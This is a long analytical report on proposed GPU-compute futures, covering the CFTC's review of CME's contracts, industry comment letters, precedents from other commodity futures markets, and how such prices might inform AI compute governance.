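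The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, wants this market to exist. "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute," he said in a statement carried by Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026). In the request for comment itself, the CFTC is much more cautious, and its doubts concern fungibility, standardisation and liquidity.

A commodity is fungible when buyers don't care which unit they get, and the CFTC isn't sure the industry has agreed on what a unit of computing power would be. It expects most contracts to use the hourly rent of a given chip, but says a contract could instead be based on a stated number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A contract based on tokens would suit a company that pays to use somebody else's model and never rents a chip. It would be less useful to a chip owner,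 because better software can cut the cost of a token while the chip's rent stays the same.

Compute contracts have to be standardised, because traders cannot be sure they are buying the same thing until someone fixes the provider, region and terms. The CFTC expects to need such standards for both the index behind a cash-settled contract and the chip time a seller would deliver under a physically settled one.

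In its questions on liquidity, the CFTC asks whether it should permit a contract whose price depends on data that it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil". It also asks for the number of parties who trade in each kind of rental, the share of deals at publicly disclosed prices, and the results of any independent audit. Much of this information would also be useful to compute governance. The CFTC may not have received it, because answering the request was voluntary and the firms with the best data have the most to lose by sharing it.

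The CFTC's question closest to compute governance is whether a listed contract would change how providers post rates, structure private reservations, disclose how busy their chips are, and allocate capacity among customers. A neocloud that has sold futures makes money when the index falls, so in the settlement month it has a reason to release spare chips at low prices, while one that has bought futures has a reason to hold them back. In a small on-demand market, these decisions could noticeably affect the price and availability of chips for a startup or university looking to rent that month.

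### Two extensions and a condition

CME asked the CFTC to approve its contracts. The regulator has 45 days to review a product and can add 45 more if the product raises "novel or complex issues", according to an Argus Media report on another CME contract, for round-the-clock trading in crude oil. The review of the computing contracts has followed that timetable.

金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports that the CFTC told CME on 21 September that it needed the extra 45 days, which moved the deadline to 9 November and ruled out the October launch. Counting back the full 90 days from 9 November puts the start of the review on 11 August, the day CME announced the contracts. Carmen Li, the chief executive of Silicon Data, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of derivative.

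The CFTC needed CME's consent to continue its review beyond 90 days, and asked for it. On 4 November CME agreed in writing to another 60 days, which run to 8 January 2027. 金融界, relaying reports in the Financial Times and elsewhere, says the regulator's main worries were the lack of transparent rental prices and the chance that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate those prices. The CFTC planned more meetings with the companies that produce the indices. A person familiar with the decision said the agency wanted sound foundations and would not be rushed by Wall Street.

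CME consented to the extra 60 days on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract during that time, whether by certification or approval. Traders tend to gather where others already trade, so the first exchange to open has a large advantage, and CME did not want ICE to open first while it spent two months answering the CFTC's questions. But the condition makes rivals wait just as long, even if CME's index turns out to be the weak point and a rival has a better one. The condition also does not restrict trading in Bermuda.

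Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported on 21 August that CME's Terrence Duffy had also questioned the long review of his company's contract when Kalshi already offered a similar product. CME had already sued the CFTC in June for letting Kalshi list perpetual contracts on bitcoin, as Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval* describes.

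Duffy has a point about the risk of manipulation. An event contract on GPU rents also needs a reference price, and near the threshold, moving that price by one cent is enough to turn a total loss into a full payout. But a neocloud is unlikely to support a large loan with event contracts, while a bank may well accept three years of CME futures as protection. If both contracts used a bad index, CME's could therefore cause much more widespread damage.

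As of early December 2026 the CFTC has announced no decision, and neither CME nor ICE has any GPU futures trading.

### Who wrote to the regulator

The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Most of the public disagreement is over the index and how long the CFTC should take to decide on it.

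Those who want trading to start quickly mostly argue that existing law is good enough. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reports that Ornn, whose index ICE plans to use, asked the CFTC to apply the current statute flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in its letter that without an American futures market, price discovery could move to scattered platforms or offshore. The Bermuda perpetuals make the offshore risk more than hypothetical. That risk is probably the best argument for approval on compute governance grounds, since American officials can demand records far more easily from an exchange in New York than from one in Bermuda.

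Don Wilson of DRW has been the most impatient. In Kutler's article for GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Wilson called it a mistake to delay the launch with a long comment period, and described Silicon Data's indices as robust and hard to manipulate. He said they draw on many neoclouds and on a trading venue called Compute Exchange. Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange with Li, who runs both it and Silicon Data. DRW, already an investor in Silicon Data, has also decided to trade the products based on its indices, according to 金融界. Wilson therefore has a stake in the indices, in a venue that supplies some of their prices, and in a firm that will trade products based on them. The CFTC asked about very similar arrangements, though these ties do not mean that the indices are wrong.

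At a meeting of the CFTC's innovation advisory committee, some members called for safe harbours or exemptions so that firms could test compute derivatives before a wider launch, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Wilson disagreed, saying there was no need "to reinvent the wheel" for a new technology and that the normal listing process would be enough if an exchange could show sound pricing.

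The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to the crypto trading platform Hyperliquid, asked for a wider range of contracts. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) summarises its letter of 20 October. The group wants the CFTC to allow both dated and perpetual contracts, on token prices as well as GPU rents, and several competing indices if each is reliable. In return, it accepts limits on positions and on leverage, meaning the size of a bet relative to the trader's own money. It also wants venues to disclose how they calculate the regular payments on perpetuals, with examples in dollars. Allowing several indices would reduce the damage from any one bad index but divide a small market among more contracts.

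Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, made the sharpest criticism. He warned the CFTC that somebody would very probably manipulate any index built from on-demand and short-term rentals, because there are few prices and the market is thin and cheap to move. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks compute futures are useful in principle but has a similar worry, that related companies could trade with each other in an illiquid market to create an impression of demand. Unlike Piskorski, Bahou sells an index. It is built on longer contracts, so a rule based on his letter would hurt Silicon Data and help Compute Desk. Even so, his criticism fits the arithmetic above and the CFTC's own concerns better than Wilson's assurances do.

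Nearly all the positions that reached the press came from firms that would trade these contracts, invest in them or supply their prices. The accounts in 金融界 and EconoTimes quote no AI policy group, though some may have written among the more than 100 letters. The CFTC didn't make it easy for such groups to comment, since it asked about money laundering, customers' identities and selling the public a contract on a "geopolitically sensitive commodity", but not about export controls or training thresholds. Its statutory duties are to protect traders, deter manipulation and prevent systemic risk. A group that cared about who trains powerful models would have done best to argue in those terms, for instance by presenting the information-sharing arrangements the CFTC had asked about as a way to catch manipulators.

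## Whether trading will become liquid: lessons from other commodities

Most arguments for and against compute futures assume that many people will trade them. A neocloud can hedge its rental income only if somebody buys its contracts, and officials can learn from the price only if informed traders help set it. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, simulated futures on AI tokens and found that they could cut the volatility of a firm's computing costs by 62% to 78% if demand for AI applications exploded. A real firm would also need someone to trade with. Frank Partnoy, a Berkeley law professor who once designed derivatives at Morgan Stanley, told Transformer that "there have to be enough people willing to bet against you."

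### How traders measure liquidity

A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity is usually measured by volume, the number of contracts traded over a given period. Open interest is the number of contracts still outstanding at the end of the day. It better indicates whether businesses use a market, because hedgers tend to hold their contracts for months, while day traders can generate high volume but almost no open interest.

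The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept. Suppose buyers offer $2.45 per GPU-hour for H100 futures and sellers ask $2.55. A neocloud hedging a year's rent on 1,000 chips has to sell 12,000 of CME's contracts. It gets $2.45, five cents below the midpoint, which costs it $438,000, or 2% of the $21.9 million of rent it is protecting. With a one-cent spread the cost would be $43,800. In a thin market the cost could exceed $438,000, because buyers might not take all 12,000 contracts at $2.45 and the price would drop as the neocloud sold.

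### How often new contracts fail

Most new futures contracts fail. The economist William Silber studied 130 contracts that American exchanges launched between 1960 and 1977, and counted a contract as a success if at least 10,000 traded in its third year. Only 24.6% succeeded, according to *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges* (Gorham and Kundu). *Contract Market Viability* (Rausser and Bryant, 2004) cites research showing that 58% of the commodity contracts launched between 1994 and 1998 failed the same test. *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts* (Till, 2015) puts the failure rate of early financial futures, launched between 1975 and 1982, at 64%, though some of the most heavily traded contracts in the world were also launched in that period.

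Gorham and Kundu followed 916 new American contracts from 1956 to 2010. The median contract lasted three years, and slightly more than half had no trading in their fifth year. 104 contracts traded fewer than 100 times in total, while five traded more than a billion times each.

Compute futures could easily pass Silber's test. At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 CME contracts cover about $18 million of rent, so the neocloud in the example above would alone make the contract a success. Gorham and Kundu reserve "highly successful" for contracts that trade more than a million times in their fifth year. For CME's contract, that would mean about $1.8 billion of rent, which is less than half a percent of Bandi's low estimate for a year's computing. An exchange could be pleased with such a contract, though its price might still be a poor guide to most of the compute market.

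### What a contract needs

When the CFTC listed the qualities that compute may lack, it cited Carlton's *Futures markets* (1984), which surveys why contracts succeed and fail. In Rausser and Bryant's summary of his findings, a futures market does best when the price is uncertain, the underlying trade is large, and the industry has many firms and little vertical integration. Vertically integrated companies make their own supplies, so they have less need to hedge the price. Carlton also observed that successful contracts tend to cover goods whose prices governments don't hold steady.

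Rausser and Bryant add that the industry must accept the price on which the contract settles, and that traders need protection against default, which a clearing house supplies. They also say the contract must attract both buyers and sellers who have risks to hedge, because contracts that suit only one side typically have very low volume.

A liquid market also needs market makers, who quote prices when no hedger wants the other side of a trade. They are more willing to do this if they can offset their risk in a related market. In 1981 three American exchanges launched futures on bank certificates of deposit. CME's market makers could hedge in Treasury-bill futures on the same trading floor, and within two years CME had all the business, according to Gorham and Kundu. Market makers in GPU futures have no hedge as good. Nvidia shares and electricity futures are liquid, but neither closely tracks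 the price of renting an H100.

The certificates of deposit also show how trading concentrates on one exchange. Each new trader makes a market cheaper for the next, so similar contracts on rival exchanges seldom both survive. It is less certain that the first exchange to list a contract will win. Gorham and Kundu found that original contracts had nearly three times the average lifetime volume of imitations, but that 30% of imitations were highly successful by their fifth year, compared with 19% of originals. CME insists that no rival list first, but this may therefore be worth less than CME thinks.

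### Bandwidth trading around 2000

In the late 1990s, telephone and network companies sold long-distance data capacity in private contracts that often ran for years, and few of the prices were public. The energy company Enron set out to trade this capacity as it already traded natural gas. In December 1999 it announced its first deal, a monthly contract with the network operator Global Crossing for a 45-megabit-per-second link between New York and Los Angeles. Enron built switching sites, called pooling points, where it could connect any seller's circuit to any buyer, so the trades ended in physical delivery.

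The other keen traders were mostly energy companies, such as Williams and Dynegy. The big telephone companies, which owned much of the network, largely stayed away, and a public price would have weakened their position in private negotiations. Carriers had laid far more fibre than anyone needed, and prices fell steeply. A buyer who expects lower prices next year has little reason to lock in today's. Enron was the market maker on its own trading platform, and the bandwidth market collapsed when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Xing still lists bandwidth as a commodity without futures.

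A good bandwidth price would have helped the government. In 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated an industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but researchers who measured it found that it was doubling about once a year. A deep market in future capacity might have exposed the mistake before investors spent so much on fibre. Enron's market was too small and too short-lived to do that, and officials learned most of what they knew about it from the fraud investigations afterwards.

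GPU futures may face many of the same problems, since compute also has long private contracts and large owners who gain from secrecy. But a clearing house would be the counterparty to trades, as Enron was for bandwidth, so one trader's bankruptcy shouldn't end the market. AI chips have also been scarce in 2026, which gives buyers a reason to hedge that bandwidth buyers lacked.

### Memory-chip futures

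DRAM, the working memory in computers, looks like a better candidate for futures than bandwidth. Chips of the same type are nearly interchangeable, and their prices swing sharply. Exchanges proposed DRAM futures several times from the late 1980s onwards, but none of them built a lasting, liquid market before 2026.

DRAM had enough price data to support a futures contract, but too few hedgers. Large computer makers negotiate prices directly with chip makers, and the rest trades on a smaller spot market. The Taiwanese firm DRAMeXchange has surveyed both kinds of price since 2000, so a contract could have settled in cash against its averages. But Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron came to make most of the world's DRAM, and their largest customers could manage price risk within their own supply contracts. Chip makers also replaced each generation of memory after a few years, so an exchange would have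 had to introduce a new contract just as traders were getting used to the old one.

Between 1999 and 2002, several DRAM makers secretly fixed prices. The US Justice Department eventually collected more than $700 million in fines. It built its case with help from Micron, a cartel member, rather than from published prices. A liquid futures market would have given prosecutors more prices to study, but those prices would have been traders' forecasts of what the cartel would charge.

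### Electricity futures in the American West and East

Like GPU-hours, electricity is costly to store and its value depends on its location. American utilities used to sell wholesale power to one another at regulated or privately negotiated prices. As competition grew in the 1990s, NYMEX, the exchange on which CME now plans to list compute, launched two electricity futures in March 1996, one for delivery at the California-Oregon border and the other for delivery at Palo Verde in Arizona. Each contract covered 736 megawatt-hours, and a seller who held it until it expired had to deliver the power over transmission lines.

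Utilities and power marketers traded both contracts actively for a couple of years. But a utility elsewhere in the West faced a large gap between its local price and the price at the delivery point. Trading declined from 1998, as California opened its own power exchange and then suffered a severe crisis. NYMEX withdrew its electricity futures in early 2002 because hardly anyone was using them.

It tried again in 2003 with a cash-settled contract based on prices in the area served by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. This time the market grew, and electricity futures now trade at hubs across the country. Cash settlement helped because banks and hedge funds could trade without having to supply power. The quality of the settlement price probably mattered at least as much. PJM calculates prices for thousands of points on its grid in order to run the system and pay generators,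 so the index is a by-product of real transactions on a very large scale. Cahill points out that federal rules also require grid operators to publish such prices.

Regulators learned a great deal about electricity, mainly from rules for the physical market. Since 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has required power sellers to report their wholesale contracts and sales every quarter. Electricity futures add a forecast to that record. Exchanges want to list compute futures before any such record exists for compute.

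### Iron ore after annual pricing

For about four decades, the big miners and steelmakers set the price of iron ore once a year in private talks. Once one large miner and one steelmaker agreed on a price, the others usually followed it. Three companies, Vale, Rio Tinto and BHP, sold roughly two-thirds of the ore shipped by sea. By Carlton's standard, this industry was poorly suited to a futures market.

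Annual pricing broke down when the annual price moved too far from the spot price. Smaller Chinese mills had created a growing spot market, and when spot prices crashed in late 2008, many mills abandoned their contract cargoes and bought cheaper ones on the spot market. When spot prices later rose above the annual price, the miners had reason to want spot pricing too, and BHP pushed hardest for the change. In 2010 the industry dropped the annual talks and moved to contracts priced from published indices. Price-reporting firms such as Platts compiled the indices from sales of a standard 62% iron ore delivered to China.

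Singapore's exchange had begun clearing cash-settled swaps on such an index in 2009. (In a swap, which is similar to a futures contract, one side pays a fixed price and the other pays whatever the index turns out to be.) Miners, mills, trading houses and banks used the swaps. As more physical contracts were priced off the index, more firms had a risk that the swaps could hedge almost exactly. The Dalian exchange in China added a physically delivered future in 2013, which attracted heavy speculative trading.

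Governments on both sides of the iron ore trade use the public price. Australia's Treasury includes an assumption about it in the federal budget, because mining profits bring in so much tax. China, the largest buyer, could see every day what its mills were paying, and in 2022 it set up a state company to bargain for many of them together. The public price made the cost of the miners' market power easier to measure, though it didn't give China any control over them.

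### How compute compares

| | Storable? | Main suppliers | Product stays the same? | Widely accepted price? | Liquid futures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, 2000 | No | Large carriers and many new ones | No | No | No |
| DRAM | For a time | Three large makers | No | Partly, from surveys | No |
| Electricity, eastern US | Barely | Many generators | Yes | Yes, from grid operators | Yes |
| Iron ore | Yes | Three large miners | Yes | Yes, from cargo sales | Yes |
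| Compute | No | Four hyperscalers | No | Not yet | Not yet |

Four cases can't prove much, but they suggest which of compute's weaknesses matter. Perishability probably isn't a serious one, as electricity shows. According to Till, CME introduced the first futures on a non-storable commodity, live cattle, in the 1960s, and by 1980 they were its largest contract.

The small number of suppliers is a bigger problem, although a concentrated market can still become liquid. *Compute as a Commodity*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, estimates that the four largest hyperscalers hold about 69% of the supply of H100s. The three largest miners had a similar share of seaborne iron ore. But the miners sold their ore to other companies, while hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves and rent out others under long contracts. Iron ore trading became liquid when the largest sellers wanted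 prices to follow an index, and there is little sign yet that Amazon or Microsoft wants that for compute.

The turnover of chips looks most damaging to liquidity. A megawatt-hour in 2030 will be the same product as one in 2025, as Cahill observes, but an H100-hour may by then have no meaningful rental market. Xing puts the gap between Nvidia's chip generations at 18 to 24 months. A trader who buys the last of CME's 36 monthly B200 contracts is therefore also betting on how one or two later generations will affect the B200's value. Even with only two chips, CME would divide traders among 72 contracts, each with its own price.

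Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and its rental price was rising in 2026, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. A contract can be useful for four or five years even if nobody trades it by the tenth year.

Compute prices are easily volatile enough for a futures market, since H100 rents can rise by more than half in a month. Demand for hedging is strong among neoclouds but weaker among the AI companies that would buy futures from them, because the largest own their chips or have already fixed prices in long contracts. Startups and smaller AI businesses are exposed to price changes but often lack the cash for margin payments. If they don't trade, speculators will have to buy most of the futures that neoclouds want to sell, and will demand a discount.

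Variant reaches a similar result. It rates compute well for volatility and for having brokers who can arrange physical delivery, middling for the lack of other ways to hedge, and poorly for concentrated supply and the lack of a standard unit. It concludes that the market may be too early to support robust futures. Variant invites startups in this field to get in touch, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market's prospects. However, it thanks Andrawes Bahou of Compute Desk, which sells a rival index, for his comments on the essay.

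### What has traded so far

Trading in compute so far has been tiny. The research firm Allium counted $4.4 million of trades in Kalshi's GPU rental contracts up to 27 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That equals a year's rent on about 200 H100s at $2.50 an hour each. Polymarket, a crypto-based prediction market, had traded $285,000. Kalshi had about 517,000 contracts outstanding, but an event contract typically pays no more than a dollar.

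Those prices weren't very informative either. Two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final value, by Allium's count. Traders in a healthy market should have been closer by then. In July Kalshi also began publishing forward curves (lists of expected rents for successive future dates) for three Nvidia chips. Cahill notes that Kalshi derives them from its own contracts rather than from rental deals. An official who consulted one that month was therefore looking at a forecast based on small bets by a handful of people.

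Allium's count ends in July and excludes the perpetual futures in Bermuda. Kalshi has grown quickly since then, but that growth is weak evidence about compute. Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that the 4,124% rise was across the whole venue. Some brokers were arranging real hedges, but an economist she cites thought that parlays, which combine several bets into one, drove most of the increase.

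Private deals are harder to count. In May 2026 the trading firm FalconX announced what it called the first privately negotiated swap on the price of compute, based on Ornn's H100 index. FalconX didn't disclose the swap's size, and Cahill treats it as a test of the market's infrastructure rather than a sign that the market is mature. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market* reports that major commodity brokers were preparing to offer compute derivatives.

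### The exchanges' reply

The exchanges and their partners can fairly answer that every futures market starts small. Ornn's chief executive, Kush Bavaria, told Markets Media that compute lacks the tools for transferring risk that every other major commodity relies on. On this view, thin trading is a reason to list futures, because businesses can't hedge with them until an exchange offers them.

Their view has some historical support. CME launched currency futures in 1972, and trading took off about seven years later, according to Gorham and Kundu. When NYMEX opened natural gas futures in 1990, traders exchanged 918 contracts on the first day. By the time Till wrote, daily volume had passed 270,000. Oil companies scorned oil futures at first, and one oil executive called them "a way for dentists to lose money", but the industry was using them within a few years.

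But changes in the physical market helped make both oil and gas trading liquid. After oil-producing countries nationalised their fields in the 1970s, companies that had relied on long-term contracts had to buy on the spot market. American gas became tradable as Congress removed price controls. In both cases, many firms suddenly faced a new price risk. For compute, Variant thinks the spread of AI models that anyone can download could be the equivalent change. Thousands of businesses would then rent chips to run these models, and they could use almost any provider, since running a finished model is less demanding on hardware than training one. This is a plausible route to a liquid market, though the market would serve the small deployments that compute governance handles poorly.

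Regulatory delay can also hurt a new futures market. Economists proposed futures on American consumer prices in 1973, when inflation was a serious worry, but regulatory delays held up the launch until 1985, when the worry had passed. According to Till, only two contracts traded in all of 1987. If the CFTC keeps exchanges waiting until chips are plentiful and rental prices are stable, GPU futures could also attract little trading.

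The venues disagree about how to standardise compute contracts. Some companies want a universal unit of compute, while Kalshi prefers separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 (Bulusu 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). Separate contracts fit each firm's costs more closely, and related contracts can support one another, as soybean, soybean oil and soybean meal futures do. But hedgers often choose liquidity over a close fit. In the 1950s exchanges repeatedly tried to launch wheat futures for the Pacific Northwest, but local merchants kept using Chicago's contract, which matched their prices less well but cost little to trade. Till presents the regional contracts as an example of redundancy. Similarly, firms may use one chip's futures contract as a rough hedge for all the others.

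The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years, mainly because chips change so fast and the largest owners have little reason to take part. A modest market in futures on a single chip is still quite possible for the nearest months, and would be enough to help some neoclouds. Liquidity usually takes much longer to develop in the later months, which matter most to lenders and forecasters of the cost of training a large model. NYMEX waited until 1997, seven years after launch, to extend its gas futures to 36 months. CME intends to offer 36 months of GPU futures from launch, and the most distant contracts may go for weeks without a trade.

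## What futures prices could tell regulators

Even a small futures market produces public prices that officials can read without asking any company for data. How much officials can learn about the future from these prices depends on whether traders can store the good.

### Storable goods and GPU-hours

Suppose wheat costs $6 a bushel in June. A trader can buy a bushel, pay about 6 cents in interest and 15 cents for storage, and deliver it in September at a total cost of $6.21. If September futures traded at $6.50, the trader could buy wheat, sell futures and lock in 29 cents a bushel. Others would copy the trade, raising the spot price and lowering the futures price until the profit disappeared. The result is the cost-of-carry formula:

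F = S × e^((r + c − y)T)

F is the futures price, S is today's spot price, r is the yearly interest rate (4% here), c is the yearly cost of storage as a share of the price (10%), and T is the time in years (0.25). The convenience yield, y, is the benefit of having wheat on hand, for example for a mill that can't risk running out. The example sets it to zero. When stocks are ample, the September price can therefore be calculated almost entirely from the June price, interest and storage costs, so it adds little forecast.

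Nobody can buy a GPU-hour in June and deliver it in September, so the two prices can drift apart. For compute the formula is

F = E(S) + π

where E(S) is the average spot price that traders expect at settlement and π is the risk premium. If traders expect $2.50 and a neocloud is so keen to hedge that it sells at $2.40, the premium is minus 10 cents.

*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that many jobs have a deadline rather than a start time, so users can delay them even though unused capacity can't be saved for later. This links prices a few hours apart, but not prices in June to prices in September.

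Chips also last for years, although they lose value. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) keeps the carry formula but subtracts a rate of obsolescence, which it sets at 25% a year for about two and a half years after a chip's successor ships. If the other terms cancel out, an H100-hour that costs $2.50 today has a one-year forward price of $2.50 × e^(−0.25), or $1.95. According to the paper, no unique arbitrage price exists in such a market, so arbitrage can't hold the forward price at $1.95. The figure is still a useful baseline, because a futures curve that falls by a fifth over a year may reflect only the chip's aging.

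### The risk premium in electricity

The standard theory of the premium for a good that can't be stored comes from electricity. Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, modelled power producers trading with retailers who buy at the wholesale price and sell to households at a fixed one. In simplified form, their result is

F − E(S) = −a × Var(S) + b × Skew(S)

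with a and b both positive. The variance, Var(S), measures how widely spot prices range. The skewness, Skew(S), is positive when large upward spikes are more likely than equally large drops. The premium therefore falls with variance and rises with skewness.

Both effects come from the retailer's profits. Suppose the retailer charges households 12 cents a unit. On a quiet day it buys 100 units at 5 cents and earns $7. On a busy day it buys 130 units at 6 cents and earns $7.80. This retailer worries more about quiet days and has little reason to buy power in advance, which leaves the forward price below the expected spot price. But if it also faces a day when it has to buy 150 units at 30 cents, it loses $27. To avoid such losses it will pay extra for forward power, and the premium turns positive.

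Studies of real electricity prices give this theory mixed support. Van Koten (2016), in *Forward Premia in Electricity Markets with Fixed and Flexible Retail Rates*, lists 16 tests of the variance and skewness effects, of which six support the effects, four partly support them and six do not. He also simulated data from the model. When retail prices were fixed, as in the original model, the premium mostly rose with variance and fell with skewness, which is the reverse of the published result. The published signs held when retail prices adjusted to demand. Ullrich, in *Equilibrium forward risk premiums in electricity markets*, added limits on generating capacity to the model and found that the sign of the variance effect depends on whether the expected spot price is above or below the retail price.

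The closest match to the electricity retailer in compute is a company that rents chips and sells AI subscriptions at a flat monthly price. In calm times it may see little need to hedge, while neoclouds with loans to repay are eager to sell futures, so futures prices will probably understate the rent that traders expect. When a shortage seems likely, the subscription company will want protection too, and futures prices may overstate the expected rent. A futures price of $3.00 could therefore reflect an expected rent of $3.20 less a 20-cent discount, or $2.70 plus a 30-cent premium for protection. Xing applies the electricity model directly to AI tokens and predicts a positive premium once demand becomes volatile and skewed, but the electricity evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

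An official could estimate the premium by comparing several years of futures prices with the rents that followed, but compute has no such history. The premium may also be large at first. *The Price of Power*, written when the American wholesale power market was still immature, found that the price of risk was a very important part of forward prices. If the premium moves slowly, daily changes in the price of a compute future should be easier to interpret than the price level.

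### Kalshi's forward curve

Kalshi's forward curve gave officials an early chance to try reading such prices. For each chip, an algorithm combined weekly and monthly event contracts, extending up to a year ahead, into one curve of expected rental prices, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*. Nobody could trade the curve itself. Kalshi offered it as a reference price for private deals, according to the launch statement carried in Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026).

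To get an expected rent from yes-or-no contracts, one starts with a ladder of them at different price levels. A contract that pays $1 if the rent ends above $6 and trades at 67 cents implies a 67% chance, ignoring any risk premium. Subtracting neighbouring contracts gives the chance of each price band. Macro Markets, a site that displays prices from Polymarket, showed these odds in early December for the H200's average rent that month:

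| Rent above | Chance | Band just below this level | Chance of that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 99% | Under $5.00 | 1% |
| $5.25 | 98% | $5.00 to $5.25 | 1% |
| $5.50 | 91% | $5.25 to $5.50 | 7% |
| $5.75 | 81% | $5.50 to $5.75 | 10% |
| $6.00 | 67% | $5.75 to $6.00 | 14% |

The expected rent is the average of the bands, weighted by their chances. But two-thirds of the weight is above $6.00, and these five contracts don't show how far above. If rents in that top band average $6.50, the expected rent is about $6.22. If they average $7.50, it is $6.89. Contracts with higher price thresholds would show where in this band rents are expected to fall, if enough people traded them. Armani (2026) reconstructed the implied rents in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* and found that he could not estimate a rent from the Kalshi trades in some weeks of 2026.

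The early forecasts missed a large rise. The B200's forward price was $5.41 in mid-July, according to the brokerage Bernstein, cited in The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* (2026). The Ornn index, which Kalshi's contracts settle on, was about $7.10 on 20 July by Armani's figures, so the curve implied a substantial fall. By 28 November the B200's implied rent was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That figure may rest on a different index, but two H100 measures differed by 29% in October, and even a gap of that size would explain less than half of the increase from $5.41.

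Hedging by neoclouds could have pushed the forward price below what traders expected. But Bernstein's analysts described the trading as mostly speculative, so a poor forecast from a thin market seems more likely. One forecast that was too low during a boom doesn't show that such forward curves are usually too low.

In September the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap an AI price tracker over national security concerns, Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) reported. One plausible worry is that a public price curve also helps foreign governments judge how scarce American compute is. Officials can't easily keep that information to themselves and still have a market, because traders need to see a price to correct it.

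### Forecasting the build-out

Bandi's July 2026 paper, *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, explains why compute rents should reflect conditions across the whole industry. In passages that the CFTC quotes, the paper places compute between infrastructure and the production of models. Its price reflects the supply costs of chips, energy and running data centres, as well as demand, which comes from the value of training and using models and ultimately from how widely people adopt AI.

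The paper's estimate of the value of a year's computing spans a threefold range, from $430 billion to $1.3 trillion. Any such estimate requires valuing an hour of each chip's time, and list prices for the same H100 differ by a factor of two or three between specialist clouds and Azure. Reliable prices for longer rentals would help narrow the range.

In theory, the rental price also applies to firms that use their own chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that a hyperscaler that could rent out an H100 for $2.40 an hour gives up $2.40 for each hour it uses the chip itself, so the market rent shows the value of its least valuable internal work. The paper uses the same $2.40 to price construction delays. By that method, a six-month delay to a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $1.05 billion in lost computing. If futures prices for the next two years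 were high, grid planners and permitting offices could therefore expect builders to pay heavily for faster power connections.

The reasoning is weaker for companies tied to long contracts. Smalera (2026) reports in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* that OpenAI has committed $38 billion to Amazon over seven years and more than $300 billion to Oracle over five. OpenAI can't readily cut those costs when hourly rents fall. Smalera also reports that, over about six months to July 2026, one-year contract rents rose by roughly 38% while listed spot rents fell by about 28%. An official who watched only the spot price would have wrongly concluded that contract rents were falling too.

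Even an accurate price forecast doesn't reveal quantities. A high futures price for next year could result from strong demand or late data centres, and a low one from a glut of chips or weak demand for AI. Officials also need figures on chip deliveries and power connections to tell these causes apart. If rental prices rise while deliveries stay on schedule, demand is the likely cause.

Futures would be more directly useful for estimating the future cost of crossing a training threshold. The EU's notification duty applies at 10²⁵ operations. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that threshold, at a cost of $17.5 million if each hour costs $2.50. If next year's futures rose to $5, the forecast cost would double to $35 million, and the regulator could revise its estimate of how many companies can afford such a run.

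### Measuring the effect of a new restriction

When a government announces a new rule, futures prices should move as soon as traders work out how it will affect rents. Economists have studied this in the European Union's carbon market, where companies must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Diego Känzig collected more than a hundred EU announcements about the supply of allowances and measured how far carbon futures moved on the day of each. He then used these movements to estimate the effects of carbon policy on energy prices, emissions and the wider economy.

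Sometimes the price reaction is obvious. In April 2013 the European Parliament rejected a plan to delay auctions of 900 million allowances, and carbon prices fell by more than a third within hours. Traders had expected allowances to become scarcer, and the vote made that less likely.

A similar study of compute would compare futures prices just before and just after an announcement. Whether prices rose or fell would help show which effect was larger. A moratorium on new data centres should raise rents for compute delivered in two or three years but have little effect on next month's. A licensing rule for large training runs should lower rents if it deters developers. A ban on selling chips to China could lower American rents by leaving more chips for American buyers, but that drop would be little evidence of whether the ban was working in China. Officials would need to compare American and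 Chinese rents to judge that, and could start with the daily index from Shanghai Metals Market.

The price change reflects only the part of the announcement that traders hadn't expected. If a rule will lower rents by 20 cents and traders already think it 75% likely, the price has fallen by about 15 cents before the announcement and drops only 5 cents more on the day:

jump = (1 − probability already in the price) × full effect

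An official who took the 5-cent jump as the policy's full effect would underestimate that effect by three-quarters. Leaks, or trading on advance knowledge of the policy, would shrink the jump further.

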